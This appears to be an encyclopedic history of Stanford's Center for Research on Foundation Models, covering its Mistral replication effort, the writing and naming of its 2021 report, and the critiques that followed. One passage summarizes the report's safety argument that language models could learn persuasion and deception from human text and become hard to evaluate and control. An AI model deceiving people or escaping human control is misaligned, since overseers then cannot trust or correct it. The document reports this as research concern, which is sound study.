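# The founding of Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and the writing of its 2021 report

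## From a plan to copy GPT-3 to a Stanford research community, 2020 to spring 2021

The Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) is an interdisciplinary research center within Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which launched it in August 2021 with the computer scientist Percy Liang as director. The center had more than 175 researchers from over ten departments, according to HAI's launch announcement, *Introducing the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM)* (2021). Its first product was *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021), a 200-page report written by more than 100 people and led by Liang and the PhD student Rishi Bommasani. The report coined the term "foundation model" and defined it as any model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

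### Pretraining, BERT and GPT-3

The best-known foundation models of the time were large language models, which learn to predict words in text. A language model consists mostly of numbers called parameters, which training adjusts gradually to improve its predictions. The number of parameters is a rough measure of the model's size. Developers can train on enormous amounts of text because the words to be predicted are already in it, so nobody has to label it by hand. This first, expensive stage is called pretraining. In the next stage, adaptation, a developer fits the pretrained model to a particular job, such as answering questions, either by training it further on examples of that job (fine-tuning) or, with later models, by writing instructions into the text it receives (the prompt).

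BERT, a Google model of 2018, made the two-stage method of pretraining and fine-tuning standard in language research. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained it mainly to recover a random 15 percent of the words in a collection of books and Wikipedia articles totalling about 3.3 billion words. The larger of its two main versions had 340 million parameters. Fine-tuned separately for each task, BERT set records on eleven language tasks. Anyone who started from the pretrained model could repeat the fine-tuning for each result in an hour or less on a single Google cloud processor. Bommasani and colleagues date the era of foundation models from about this point, for a reason as much sociological as technical, because pretraining language models was one specialty among several before 2019, and afterwards most of the field built on BERT or a handful of models like it.

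GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, changed the adaptation stage. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable model before it, and tested it without fine-tuning. They described a task in the prompt, often with 10 to 100 worked examples, and the model continued the text. On TriviaQA, a test of trivia questions, it scored 64.3 percent with an instruction alone and 71.2 percent with examples. The second score was a record for models that answered without looking anything up, including fine-tuned ones. GPT-3 did poorly on some other tests, including several of reading comprehension.

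This ability to pick up a task from the prompt is called in-context learning. Bommasani and colleagues treat it as a prime example of emergence, meaning behavior that arises from training without anyone building it in, and describe it as "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise." The claim that it wasn't anticipated is slightly overstated, because GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, had shown a weak form of in-context learning, and Brown and colleagues built GPT-3 partly to test their guess that the ability would grow with model size.

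Companies made almost all of these models. Bommasani and colleagues name Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Huawei, along with the startups OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and find one notable exception, the nonprofit research institute AI2. Pretraining required more computing power and more complicated engineering than nearly any university group could manage. Companies also withheld much of the material researchers needed. OpenAI let a limited pool of people send prompts to GPT-3 but did not release the model, and it had not released the training data for GPT-2 either. Academics could still learn a good deal from small models wherever performance changes smoothly with size. But researchers had seen in-context learning work well only in large models, so anyone who wanted to study how it arises needed to train one.

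### The idea of a Stanford GPT-3

Two participants, Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, have described what happened next at Stanford. Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist, interviewed Bommasani in April 2022 and Liang in June 2022 for the podcast of his course CS224U. Both spoke more than a year after the events, and Bommasani was not involved at the very beginning.

Liang came to GPT-3 as a skeptic. He had worked on the robustness of machine learning, particularly on showing that systems with superhuman benchmark scores failed outside familiar test conditions. GPT-3 "just blew my socks off," he later told the AI company Imbue (2024). He was impressed that a model trained only to predict the next word could do such a broad range of tasks, including summarizing documents, translating, holding a dialogue and reformatting dates. He had also found BERT's higher scores across many benchmarks impressive,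 but not transforming, and he told Potts, "I would not have started a center based on BERT."

On October 14, 2020, researchers from OpenAI, which had made GPT-3, met with researchers from HAI and several other universities to discuss the model. The group included computer scientists, linguists, philosophers and political scientists. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) summarized the discussion without saying who had said what, as the Chatham House Rule requires. One estimate was that the leading developers had perhaps six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. According to *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI* (Lynch, 2021), the proposals included more money and computing for universities, so that academics could build and evaluate such models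 themselves.

This is very probably the meeting that Potts mentioned to Bommasani, though Potts could not remember the date. He paraphrased the OpenAI side's attitude as "Why can't you guys just do this?" and wondered whether Chris Ré, a Stanford computer scientist, had been thinking along the same lines.

Bommasani credits Ré with the "crazy idea" of building GPT-3 in-house, and dates it to the end of 2020 or the winter that followed. He says Ré then brought in Liang. Liang remembers a quick conversation with Ré about why Stanford shouldn't train a GPT-3, "almost kind of a whimsical thought experiment," but doesn't say when it happened or which of them raised the idea. He adds that they took the idea to Fei-Fei Li, Christopher Manning and others at HAI, which Bommasani doesn't mention. The two accounts are compatible, but only Bommasani, who arrived later, credits the idea to Ré alone.

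Liang also described a second starting point to Potts, a feeling at HAI that industry was driving these models and that academia should work out what it could offer. In his written summary of the interview, Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* (2022), Potts put the GPT-3 clone first and the broader mission second. That order seems right, since Bommasani independently gives the same one.

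### The Mistral project

The training effort was called Mistral (no connection to the French company Mistral AI). Siddharth Karamcheti, a PhD student in Liang's group, and Laurel Orr, a postdoctoral researcher with Ré, led it, and Bommasani joined along the way. They planned to reproduce GPT-2 as a warm-up and then move on to GPT-3. They began with the two smallest versions of GPT-2, which had 124 million and 355 million parameters. GPT-3 was about 1,400 times as large as the first and about 500 times as large as the second. Nobody expected the warm-up to be hard, but it took six or seven months.

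The team described the technical work in a post in late August 2021 (Stanford CRFM, 2021). They built on Transformers, Hugging Face's software library, because language researchers already knew it and a large community maintained it. Megatron-LM, from the chip maker NVIDIA, was faster and had already been used to train very large models, but the team found it opaque and hard to modify. The drawback of Transformers was that researchers mostly used it to fine-tune existing models, and as far as the team knew, nobody had used it to train a large one from scratch.

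At 124 million parameters, runs with different random seeds, which set a model's starting conditions, predicted text about as well as OpenAI's own small GPT-2. At 355 million parameters, some runs crashed during training when the numbers inside the model grew out of control and its performance collapsed. Inexperience was at most part of the cause, because one member, Deepak Narayanan, had briefly trained a trillion-parameter model as an intern at NVIDIA.

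The problem was in attention, the step in which this type of model works out how much each word should affect how it reads another. For each word, the model computes two lists of numbers, a query *q* and a key *k*. It scores a pair of words by multiplying the query of one by the key of the other, entry by entry, adding up the products, and dividing by the square root of the lists' length *d*, which gives *q·k*/√*d*. To save memory, developers do most of this arithmetic with 16-bit numbers instead of more precise 32-bit ones, and the usual 16-bit format cannot hold anything above 65,504. In the Mistral runs, attention values sometimes exceeded that limit, and the run failed. The failures came at different points in different runs and got worse as the models got larger.

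Bommasani told Potts that the small models would also have crashed if the team had trained them for long enough. They had seemed sound only because their runs happened to end before the problem appeared.

The team found the cause by keeping detailed logs of the values in every layer, which showed the attention numbers overflowing. They also knew that the model trained properly when all the arithmetic was in 32 bits. Outside experts suggested changing settings such as the learning rate, but none of these changes worked, so the team read other people's code. GPT-Neo, an open model from the volunteer group EleutherAI, relied on a Google library that by default switched to 32 bits for the attention product alone. Megatron-LM did the same and also divided each key by its layer number, which kept the products small deep in the network. Mistral adopted both measures, and the team could then train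 both sizes reliably with nearly all the arithmetic still in the lower-precision format.

They were not happy with the result. Neither measure had a principled explanation, and some of the runs that finished showed signs of possible hidden flaws. It bothered them more that other groups had evidently met the same problem and few had written about it. The GPT-3 paper does not mention numerical precision. This fairly strongly supports the complaint that companies' publications left out what outsiders needed to repeat the work, since a capable group with good advice lost months to such an omission while training models one five-hundredth the size of GPT-3.

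The team designed its release for studying training as a process. It included five models of each size, identical in design but trained with different random seeds, so that other researchers could see how much of a model's behavior is due to chance. The team had saved 610 snapshots of each model during training. The full set came to 22 terabytes, too much to host cheaply, so the team at first put only a small part online and offered the rest on request. It also made the code and training logs public, including the logs of failed runs. In April 2022 the group had not reached its larger goal and was still trying to reproduce the biggest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

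In their post, the team wrote that building the biggest models had not been their original goal and that they wanted to make these models easier for researchers to study. This is hard to reconcile with the podcasts. Potts asked Bommasani directly whether the original vision had been to replicate GPT-3, and Bommasani confirmed that it had. The developers may have had more modest aims than Ré and Liang from the outset, or the post, which appeared just after the center's launch, may describe what the purpose had become by then.

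### From a model to a community

Liang explains the change of purpose by saying that a copy of GPT-3 would have been impressive and interesting but "isn't really the full story." A university had people whom an AI company mostly lacked. In the spring of 2021 he went around Stanford talking to them, and found that many were already working with such models or wanted to. Rob Reich, a political philosopher, was interested in what happens when a few organizations control the technology. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson wanted to understand its economic impact. Dan Ho, at the law school, was thinking about copyright and privacy, and about using the models for legal work. Russ Altman, in biomedicine, discussed with Liang how to train models for scientific discovery or the clinic. Liang at first hoped only that the center would let someone at the medical school, say, describe a problem to AI researchers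 and find a collaborator.

Bommasani remembers less of a plan. As the Mistral team trained its models, it learned that people across the university were interested in them for different reasons, and the result was "this giant list of people," something like a mailing list. He said he was proud of the community although it "wasn't very intentional." The team's own post is closer to his version, describing how conversations about Mistral's goals turned up like-minded researchers in fields from law to political science and led to the center. Liang's search for people and the discovery Bommasani remembers probably both happened, with each man recounting the part he saw.

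According to Bommasani and colleagues, an informal community of students, faculty and researchers formed at Stanford in March 2021, a date neither podcast gives. It included people from healthcare, law, ethics and economics from the start. If Mistral began when Bommasani thinks it did, its six or seven months ran to about the summer of 2021, so the community formed and took up the wider aim before the GPT-2 warm-up was finished.

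The members soon noticed how poorly they understood one another's subjects. Some did not know how the technology worked, few knew how companies developed it, and they had no shared way of thinking about the ethics. The existing literature covered only parts of these subjects, and the report grew out of the members' attempt to cover the rest.

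## How more than 100 people wrote the report, spring to August 2021

### From one-pagers to a paper

The report began as a set of short memos. Bommasani recalled on the CS224U Podcast that Liang made the first suggestion, asking people in each area to write a "one-pager" on the problems there and how they connected to foundation models. The memos were partly surveys, but at this stage the group mostly wanted to find out what its members thought, and what they did and did not understand. With so much being written, a paper of some kind seemed likely, but nobody had decided what it would look like.

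Nobody kept to one page, either. Liang continued anyway, the drafts grew, and the group gradually began to see them as a paper. In the finished version, the economics section is about three pages long, and the longest section, on the ethics of scale, is about nine.

Potts asked Bommasani whether he had volunteered to lead the writing or been pushed into it. Bommasani didn't quite answer, but said he had been involved from the outset in thinking about the different parts. His role seems to have grown from there. He had arrived at Stanford in the fall of 2020, so he was coordinating more than a hundred professors and students at the end of his first year.

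He spent the summer working toward a common standard for what the sections should discuss. Above all, he pushed the authors to write about foundation models rather than AI in general. The report therefore leaves out causal reasoning and symbolic methods (AI built on explicit rules and logic) as subjects in their own right, and Bommasani told Potts that this was deliberate. He also looked for places where one group's subject affected another's, which he considers a key part of his work, though he had a lot of help from others. These links appear as cross-references throughout the report. The AI safety section, for instance, covers what would happen if much of the economy relied on models that then failed unexpectedly, and refers the reader to the economics section.

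The 26 sections fall into four parts:

- Capabilities has six sections, including language, vision and robotics.
- Applications has three, on healthcare, law and education.
- Technology has eleven, from training and data to security and mathematical theory.
- Society has six, including fairness, misuse and the environment.

Bommasani and colleagues justify choosing the three applications by calling them pillars of society, but concede that foundation models were just as likely to affect finance, agriculture, music and the natural sciences. The choice probably also depended on who was available, as people from healthcare and law had belonged to the Stanford community since it formed in March.

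All of this took about five months. Potts, who wrote for the report himself, said he would have expected it to run years late.

### Authors, members and readers

According to a short statement in the introduction, Liang initiated the report and conceived its framing and structure. He and Bommasani led the "decentralized writing effort" and advised on individual sections, and asterisks beside their names mark them as equal contributors. Drew Hudson, a PhD student, made all the figures, working out their content with the people who wrote each section. Bommasani is listed first, Hudson second and Liang last. The other 111 authors are in alphabetical order.

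The report's page on the preprint server arXiv lists all 114 authors. The center had more than 175 members, at least 60 of whom were not among the authors.

Each section opens with the names of the people who wrote it. Bommasani and colleagues say that many discussions ran across sections and that more people usually contributed than are named. They also warn that not every author holds every view in the report. A claim in one section is therefore good evidence of what its named authors thought, but much weaker evidence of what Stanford's AI researchers thought in general.

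The groups varied in size. Thirteen people wrote the section on healthcare and biomedicine, and three wrote the one on economics: Zanele Munyikwa, Mina Lee and Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the people Liang had talked to that spring. They argue that foundation models have the features of a general-purpose technology, the economists' term for inventions such as the steam engine and electricity, which spread widely, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Using a US government database of occupations, they report that about 13 percent of occupations have a primary task related to writing, and that people in these jobs together earn more than $675 billion a year. They don't forecast wages, because the effect depends on whether the models replace workers or help them.

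Bommasani gave this section as an example when he rejected the idea that computer scientists had written about other people's subjects. He told Potts it was an economics section "written by economists." This is nearly right, though Lee was a PhD student in computer science.

Recruiting philosophers took more persuasion. Potts, a linguist, led the section on the philosophy of understanding, and joked that he had "begged" the philosopher Thomas Icard to join. When another philosopher, John Etchemendy, worried that he wasn't contributing enough, Potts pleaded with him not to leave. The other members were Eva Portelance, Dallas Card and Kaitlyn Zhou.

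They asked whether a model that learns only which symbols tend to occur together could ever understand language. The answer depends partly on what understanding is, and they distinguish three views:

- Internalism: understanding a sentence means calling up the right internal representations.
- Referentialism: it means being in a position to know what would make the sentence true.
- Pragmatism: it means being disposed to use language in the right way, whatever goes on inside.

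The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known argument against understanding in such models in 2020. They imagined a creature that intercepts messages between two people and learns the patterns well enough to impersonate one of them, but lives in a different world and has never come across the things they write about. They argued that some situation would eventually expose it. Potts and his co-authors accept this for a creature that receives only text. But a foundation model can also train on images, sound and sensor readings, and if the creature received these too, it might learn how the words relate to the things. Whether it could get enough data would then be a practical question. They conclude that skepticism about future models "may be premature," but leave open whether this kind of training would be enough.

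The philosophy section also shows the limits of the common standard. It describes self-supervision, in which the training data itself supplies the answers for the model to predict, as arguably the one characteristic that all foundation models share, though the definition at the start of the report doesn't require it. The AI safety section goes further and discusses possible future foundation models that learn by playing against themselves, as some game-playing systems do.

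Alex Tamkin, the philosopher Geoff Keeling, Jack Ryan and Sydney von Arx wrote that section, whose full title is "AI safety and alignment". AI safety is the study of accidents and large-scale risks from advanced AI, and alignment is the problem of getting a system to pursue what people actually want. Tamkin, who had co-written the summary of the October 2020 meeting, also worked on the section on the ethics of scale, as did Card and Bommasani. Along with the editing, these shared authors probably helped connect the sections.

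Anyone citing a single section has to cite the whole report and add the section number. On the report's web page, Bommasani and colleagues give the example "Bommasani et al., 2021, §5.6" for the ethics of scale. Nine people wrote that section, with the philosopher Kathleen Creel named first, but only Bommasani's name appears in the citation. The rule keeps the report together as one work, but section authors lose visible credit, and readers can easily attribute to the whole group a view that only a few of them may hold.

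On the same page, Bommasani and colleagues thank 37 people for feedback, one of whom, the legal scholar Julian Nyarko, is also an author. The others include the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, the philosopher David Chalmers and Emma Strubell, known for her work on the energy used to train language models. Some, such as Jeff Dean at Google and Jack Clark at Anthropic, worked at companies building foundation models. The acknowledgments don't specify who read which parts or what changed as a result, so these readers' influence is hard to judge. Bommasani and colleagues separately thank Vanessa Parli for helping to organize the effort.

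### Choosing the name

No existing term for the models satisfied the group. *Reflections on Foundation Models*, an October 2021 post by Bommasani and Liang, explains why. "Language model" and "large language model" were too narrow, because developers were already training similar models on images, computer code and proteins. "Self-supervised model" was too specific to how the models were trained. "Pretrained model" suggested that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining. Bommasani and colleagues add that such technical terms would not convey to people outside machine learning how much had changed.

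The group then looked for a new term. "General-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model" conveyed that one model could serve many tasks, but not that it was unfinished and needed adapting first. "Task-agnostic model" described the training but not its consequences for what people later built. Other candidates included "base model," "platform model," "inframodel," "polymodel" and "pluripotent model." The group debated for several weeks and held a tournament between the candidates, in which everyone in the center had a say. They settled on "foundation model," although Bommasani and Liang admit it was not everyone's favorite.

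They chose the word "foundation" for two reasons. A foundation is of little use until builders put something on top of it, much as developers have to adapt a foundation model before it does a particular job well. A badly made foundation also endangers everything above it, and the center wanted the term to convey how carefully developers should build these models.

The center avoided "foundational," though many people found it more natural to say. Bommasani and Liang thought the word implied that the models supply fundamental principles, which they did not believe. They point out that people speak of "shaky foundations," but "shaky and foundational" sounds odd. "Foundation model" is also an ordinary noun compound, like "language model." "Foundation" describes the model's role in the systems people build on it, and Bommasani and Liang deny that such models are by themselves the foundation of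 AI.

The metaphor describes that role well but works less well as a warning, since most people think of a foundation as solid. Bommasani and colleagues state that they could not tell whether these models were trustworthy, and Bommasani and Liang called the existing ones shaky in significant ways. But a reader who sees the term without this explanation could easily take it as praise, and critics soon objected to the name.

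The center did not intend to retire the older terms. By its definition, every large language model is a foundation model, but some foundation models don't involve language. Bommasani and Liang suggested keeping "large language model" for discussions that focus on text and size, and "pretrained model" for those that focus on adaptation. They also saw a risk that a new name would cut the models off from the history and criticism of large language models. They answered that the word "foundation" makes the older criticisms more serious, because a fault in a foundation model can affect the many systems built on it. This is a reasonable argument about what the criticisms imply, but people who use the new term may still not know of them.

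### Emergence and homogenization

Much of the report surveys existing research, but the introduction also makes an argument of its own, built on two concepts. One is emergence, the appearance of behavior that nobody built in. The other is homogenization, which means that developers of many different applications come to rely on the same few methods or models. Bommasani and colleagues trace both through three stages of AI research:

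| Stage | What emerges from training | What applications share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | How to perform the task | The learning algorithm |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | The features of the data that matter for the task | The model's architecture, or general design |
| Foundation models, from the end of 2018 | Whole abilities, such as in-context learning | The model itself |

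The report's main example of emergence is GPT-3's in-context learning, and its main example of homogenization is language researchers' reliance on BERT and a few similar models. It also describes homogenization starting across fields, as researchers applied one type of model, the Transformer, to text, images, speech, proteins and molecules.

Homogenization means that improving the shared model can improve everything built on it. This could help most in fields such as medicine and law, where data for a specific task is often scarce. But a flaw in the shared model can spread in the same way. Manufacturers of standardized parts face this problem too, and can deal with much of it by testing the part thoroughly before anyone uses it.

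Emergence makes such testing much harder, because nobody has a list of what the model can do or how it might fail. Tamkin and his co-authors give the example of addition, which GPT-3 did much better when users put commas in the input. Small changes in a prompt's wording could matter as much on other tasks, and nobody can try every prompt. Developers could therefore build many systems on one model, find nothing wrong in any of them, and later discover that they all fail in the same way. Bommasani and colleagues call reducing this risk the central ethical and safety challenge in developing foundation models further.

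The argument is sound, but the introduction overstates one step when it says that all adapted models "blindly" inherit any flaw. Adaptation can remove some flaws, and developers can add filters or other safeguards. The introduction also acknowledges that a model capable of toxic text might be tolerable if the finished system has enough precautions. Creel and her co-authors are more careful in the section on the ethics of scale, where they call for research on how far shared training data leads to uniform failures.

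They also give "homogenization" a second meaning. In the introduction it refers to developers using the same methods and models. Creel and her co-authors use it for the possible effect on people when automated decisions that once came from many different systems all come from adaptations of one. Someone whom one system wrongly rejects might then be rejected everywhere for the same arbitrary reason. The two meanings are related, but shared models don't always produce shared outcomes, and the ethics section's more cautious claim depends on that distinction.

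The AI safety section applies the idea of emergence to a model's goals. Earlier safety research had concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward, and on the danger that it would do so in a harmful way. Tamkin and his co-authors argue that goal-directed behavior could also emerge in a model that nobody had trained to pursue a goal. A language model learns from text in which people try to persuade one another, so it may learn to persuade in order to predict that text well. It might also pick up deceptive behavior from human data. Its training objective already differs from what users want, since it rewards accurate prediction of false statements as much as true ones. The authors think the problem could get worse if developers trained many agents together in a rich simulated world that encouraged deception, persuasion and strategic planning, because people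 would then struggle to evaluate and control the most capable systems. They say the models of 2021 may be far from posing catastrophic risks, and recommend studying them partly as practice for aligning more advanced ones.

### Publication and revision

The authors posted the report on arXiv on August 16, 2021, and replaced it with a second version two days later. The third version, posted on July 12, 2022, cites research from after the launch, including a 2022 paper by Kumar and colleagues, who found that training only the last part of a model can work better on unfamiliar data than fine-tuning all of it. So the authors updated at least some of the technical discussion, but it is unclear how much else they changed.

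The report's writers knew it would become dated. Dan Jurafsky, a co-author, remarked that most scientific paradigms never have a paper describing them, and that when such a paper is written, it usually comes at the end of the paradigm. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that they chose to write before the field had settled, and that much was still unclear as a result.

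## The launch, the workshop and the dispute, August to October 2021

Stanford HAI announced the center on August 18, 2021, two days after the report appeared on arXiv. In the announcement, HAI described foundation models as a new type of technology that would power future AI systems, and Liang said they were "radically changing how AI systems will be built." John Etchemendy, HAI's co-director and the philosopher whom Potts had pleaded with to stay in the philosophy group, hoped the center would become a home for open scientific study of the models.

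Liang was more guarded with the press. In Axios' *AI's shaky foundations* (2021), published the same day, he said that nobody fully understood how the models worked or what they might do, so they "actually form a shaky foundation." Critics would soon read the name "foundation model" as praise, but Liang's remark shows that the center had a less flattering reading of it before it had to defend itself.

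### The workshop

Liang and Bommasani organized an online workshop for the following week, on August 23 and 24. It ran for five hours each day. The program, published by Stanford CRFM (2021), had four sessions, each with a half-hour keynote by an outside speaker, two or three short talks by Stanford researchers, and an hour-long panel.

| Session | Keynote speaker | Subjects of the Stanford talks |
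|---|---|---|
| Opportunities and Responsibility | Jack Clark, Anthropic | Barriers to using a technology; law |
| Technological Foundations | Yejin Choi, University of Washington and AI2 | Data for robots; theory; how models learn syntax |
| Industry and Applications | Slav Petrov, Google | Economics; cheaper training; open tools for training language models |
| Harms and Society | Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face | Anti-Muslim bias; disinformation; homogenization |

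Karamcheti and Orr, who led the Mistral project, gave the talk on open training tools. Chris Ré then chaired a panel that included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist of OpenAI.

In his keynote, "Is Scale All We Need?", Petrov argued that scale was not enough. Schaeffer (2021) summarized two of his points in *Stanford's Workshop on Foundation Models*. The first was that a working model involves much more than a large network. It also depends on the training data, the training objective and various settings, and developers often have to compress the model or store some of its answers in advance because the full version is too big to use. The second was that some problems don't depend on scale at all, such as giving people the right controls over a model, justifying its decisions and managing what users expect of it.

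Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that when a technology becomes easier to use, many more people adopt it, often for purposes its makers never intended. Schaeffer imagined that within five years everyone would have a personal GPT-3 to run their email, Twitter and secret troll accounts. Dan Ho thought foundation models could fairly easily make the law more accessible to ordinary people, but warned that they were not always good at legal reasoning.

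Mitchell's keynote was titled "Cementing a Foundation of Inequity in AI." She told the audience that her first reaction had been to decline the invitation, and pointed to how homogeneous HAI's faculty had been at its founding. She didn't think this was intentional, but said that institutions tell some people they are less welcome by not thinking about it. She came because she respected many of the researchers there. The organizers had also invited the linguist Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who had led Google's AI ethics team with Mitchell, but both declined.

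Much of the criticism therefore came from outside the workshop, on Twitter, in the press and in essays. The center published several of the essays on its website, on a page called *Commentaries Responding to "On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models"*. Bommasani and Liang replied to the main objections in their October post, which also explained the name. They quoted one critic, Jitendra Malik, but mostly organized their replies by subject, without naming the critics.

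### The name and the earlier criticism

Meredith Whittaker, faculty director of the AI Now Institute, said Stanford had "renamed something that already had a name," namely large language models. In Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces*, she called this "an attempt at erasure."

The history Whittaker wanted to preserve was less than a year old. Google had fired Gebru in December 2020 after a dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper she had written with Mitchell, Bender and others. Google later fired Mitchell too. The paper questioned the size of large language models, their financial cost and environmental impact, and the biases they learn from text on the web. Whittaker worried that people who searched for "foundation model" would not find any of this.

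Whittaker was wrong to treat the two terms as synonyms, but the mistake was easy to make in 2021, when most foundation models were language models. Tech Brew corrected an article that had implied all of them were.

Bommasani and Liang replied in October that the word "foundation" gave the older criticism more weight, and that people using the new term should take care to mention the history. This doesn't really answer Whittaker, who was concerned about people who know only the name. The 2021 report cites the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, so its readers can find the criticism. Bommasani and Liang also missed an obvious chance to follow their own advice, since their post mentions neither Gebru nor the paper.

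### Whether "don't" was a possible answer

The organizers had set ten questions for the workshop, which were listed on Stanford HAI's event page, *Workshop on Foundation Models* (2021). The organizers asked, for example, which communities might benefit most from the models, who should be responsible when the models cause harm, and how universities, companies and governments could work together on developing them. Bender asked on Twitter whether "Don't" was a possible answer, and whether industry would listen if academics or governments gave it. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, made a similar complaint about the name, calling it a brilliant PR stunt that assumed any future for AI would include these models.

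Bender had a point about the questions, since none of them was about whether anyone should be building the models. One, on norms for releasing and deploying models, did leave room for a decision not to release a model.

Bommasani and Liang replied that the current trajectory was not inevitable. Developers could respect the people whose data they used instead of scraping the web indiscriminately, access to the models could widen, and power over them could become less concentrated. Bommasani later told Potts on the CS224U Podcast that "inevitable" was an interesting word for things that already existed. He thought people could still object to how future models were built. But in the same conversation Potts summed up the report's picture as "this is inevitable because they exist," which suggests the critics had some basis for seeing that attitude in it.

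The report is somewhat closer to Bender's position than this exchange suggests. In section 1.3, Bommasani and colleagues give universities a role in working out when actions at any stage, from curating data to deploying a model, should be "strictly prohibited." "Don't" was therefore a possible answer for particular practices and uses, but they did not apply it to the technology as a whole, as Bender may also have meant. Bommasani and Liang did not answer her second question, whether companies would listen.

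### Castles in the air

Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, raised his objection during the workshop. He called the models "castles in the air" because their language was not grounded, meaning that nothing connected the words to the things they stand for. "There is this fakeness," he added, according to Tech Monitor. "There is no real understanding."

Malik's written commentary, *Response on "Foundation Models"*, is milder. He says he likes the idea of training a large general model and then fine-tuning it. His own group helped pioneer this in 2014 by training a network on a large collection of images and then fine-tuning it to find objects in pictures. He also calls language models useful castles. But he rejects the idea that they could be a template for all AI research, though he allows that this may be a stronger claim than the report's writers intended.

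Malik's reason is the embodiment hypothesis, a widely held view in cognitive science that intelligence develops as an agent senses its environment and acts on it. A baby learns words in a world it can already see and touch. Malik doesn't think AI has to copy a baby's development, but he expects any broadly capable system to need perception, action, a grasp of everyday physics and some idea of what people are thinking. A model trained only on text would have none of these to connect its words to.

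Bommasani and Liang answered that foundation models could learn from more than text, much as Potts's group had argued in the philosophy section. They cited CLIP, which learned from images paired with text; MERLOT, which learned from YouTube videos and their transcripts; and PIGLeT, which combined a language model with a second network that modeled how physical objects behave. They agreed with Malik that grounding was important and said future models should have more of it.

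These examples are a good answer to the charge that foundation models can't be grounded at all, but a weaker one to the embodiment hypothesis, because watching videos is not the same as acting in the world. Only PIGLeT, of the three, dealt directly with the effects of actions. Developers have since followed the route Bommasani and Liang described. By late 2026 the leading general models routinely took images as well as text, so Malik's description of a system that had only read text no longer fits them. People still disagree about whether these models need a body to understand what the images show.

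Bommasani and Liang also denied that foundation models alone were the foundation of AI, so the two sides hardly disagreed on the largest claim. Malik's more lasting disagreement was about research strategy. After more than forty years in the field, he thought AI researchers tended to over-invest in the current approach and miss the next big idea. He wrote that it made sense for Google or Facebook to invest in language models, but that universities should pursue a range of approaches.

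### Whether the models could support anything

The psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis were much harsher in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, which took the metaphor literally. Programmers can build a web browser because the operating system underneath it stores and retrieves files with almost perfect reliability. Marcus and Davis argued that a foundation for AI should be about as dependable, and that these models were closer to "parlor tricks."

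Marcus and Davis gave several examples of errors by these models. One model mistook an apple for an iPod because someone had stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. BERT correctly completed "A robin is a" with "bird," but it also completed "A robin is not a" with "bird." GPT-3 endorsed suicide when it was tested as a source of medical advice. Marcus and Davis themselves gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and it continued with the person drinking the mixture and dying. They concluded that GPT-3 had learned which phrases tend to go together without any idea of what juice, drinking or death is.

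They listed seven abilities they considered indispensable for general intelligence, including keeping track of the current state of the world, reusing facts to draw inferences, understanding a phrase from its parts and reasoning about human values. They accused the report of assuming that foundation models would somehow acquire such abilities, without explaining how. They also quoted the report's admission that its writers did not fully understand the quality of the foundation, and asked why anyone would then choose such a grand name.

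Liang told Tech Monitor that he mostly agreed that the models lacked real understanding, but he expected people to take "longer and longer" to notice this in future models.

In their October reply, he and Bommasani defended combining foundation models with older methods, such as formal logic or programs that reason about probabilities. These methods often have to work backwards from observations to possible causes, which can mean searching an enormous number of possibilities. A foundation model could quickly suggest a likely explanation, and the more structured method could then check it. They compared this to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and the slow, deliberate kind. The proposal is sensible, but in making it they conceded that a foundation model may need something more reliable alongside it, which is close to what Marcus and Davis were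 saying.

Some of their evidence is now out of date. They wrote that foundation models were "lousy at arithmetic" and had no natural way to use databases, so the models could not even convert 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner. Models now do such tasks routinely by looking up the exchange rate and running a calculation.

Marcus and Davis had criticized the report for suggesting, without saying how, that models might one day be able to write and reason about legal briefs. In November 2026, Stanford HAI reported research by Ho on civil lawsuits filed that year in California's Santa Clara and San Francisco counties. Excluding debt collection cases, more than a third showed signs of AI use. This is evidence that people widely use AI for legal work, but it doesn't show that the models reason well about law. Reliability is still a concern, as Ho and his colleagues had enough documented cases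 of AI "hallucination," in which a model makes things up, to build a test for software that detects AI-written filings.

Marcus and Davis's last complaint was that the report encouraged tunnel vision. They quoted Bender's concern that exaggerated claims for the models would "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other research. Davis told Tech Monitor that it was already hard to publish a paper that didn't use a large language model. Bommasani and Liang answered that members of the center also worked on unrelated and even contradictory approaches, and that attention to foundation models didn't have to displace other work. Their example came from Stanford, though, and they offered no evidence about the field-wide incentives Davis had described.

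### Emergence and the time to prepare

Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley who had sat on the first panel, thought the report was too timid. In *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, he agreed that emergence and homogenization were the two most important themes, but said its writers "did not carry them to their logical conclusions."

Steinhardt began by defining emergence differently from the report, which used the word for behavior that nobody built in. He meant a change in kind that results from a change in amount, as when ice warms by a few degrees and melts. Such changes can be abrupt. GPT-3's ability to do arithmetic, for instance, appeared over a 30-fold increase in model size, and other researchers had found that similar abilities could also appear when they trained a model for longer.

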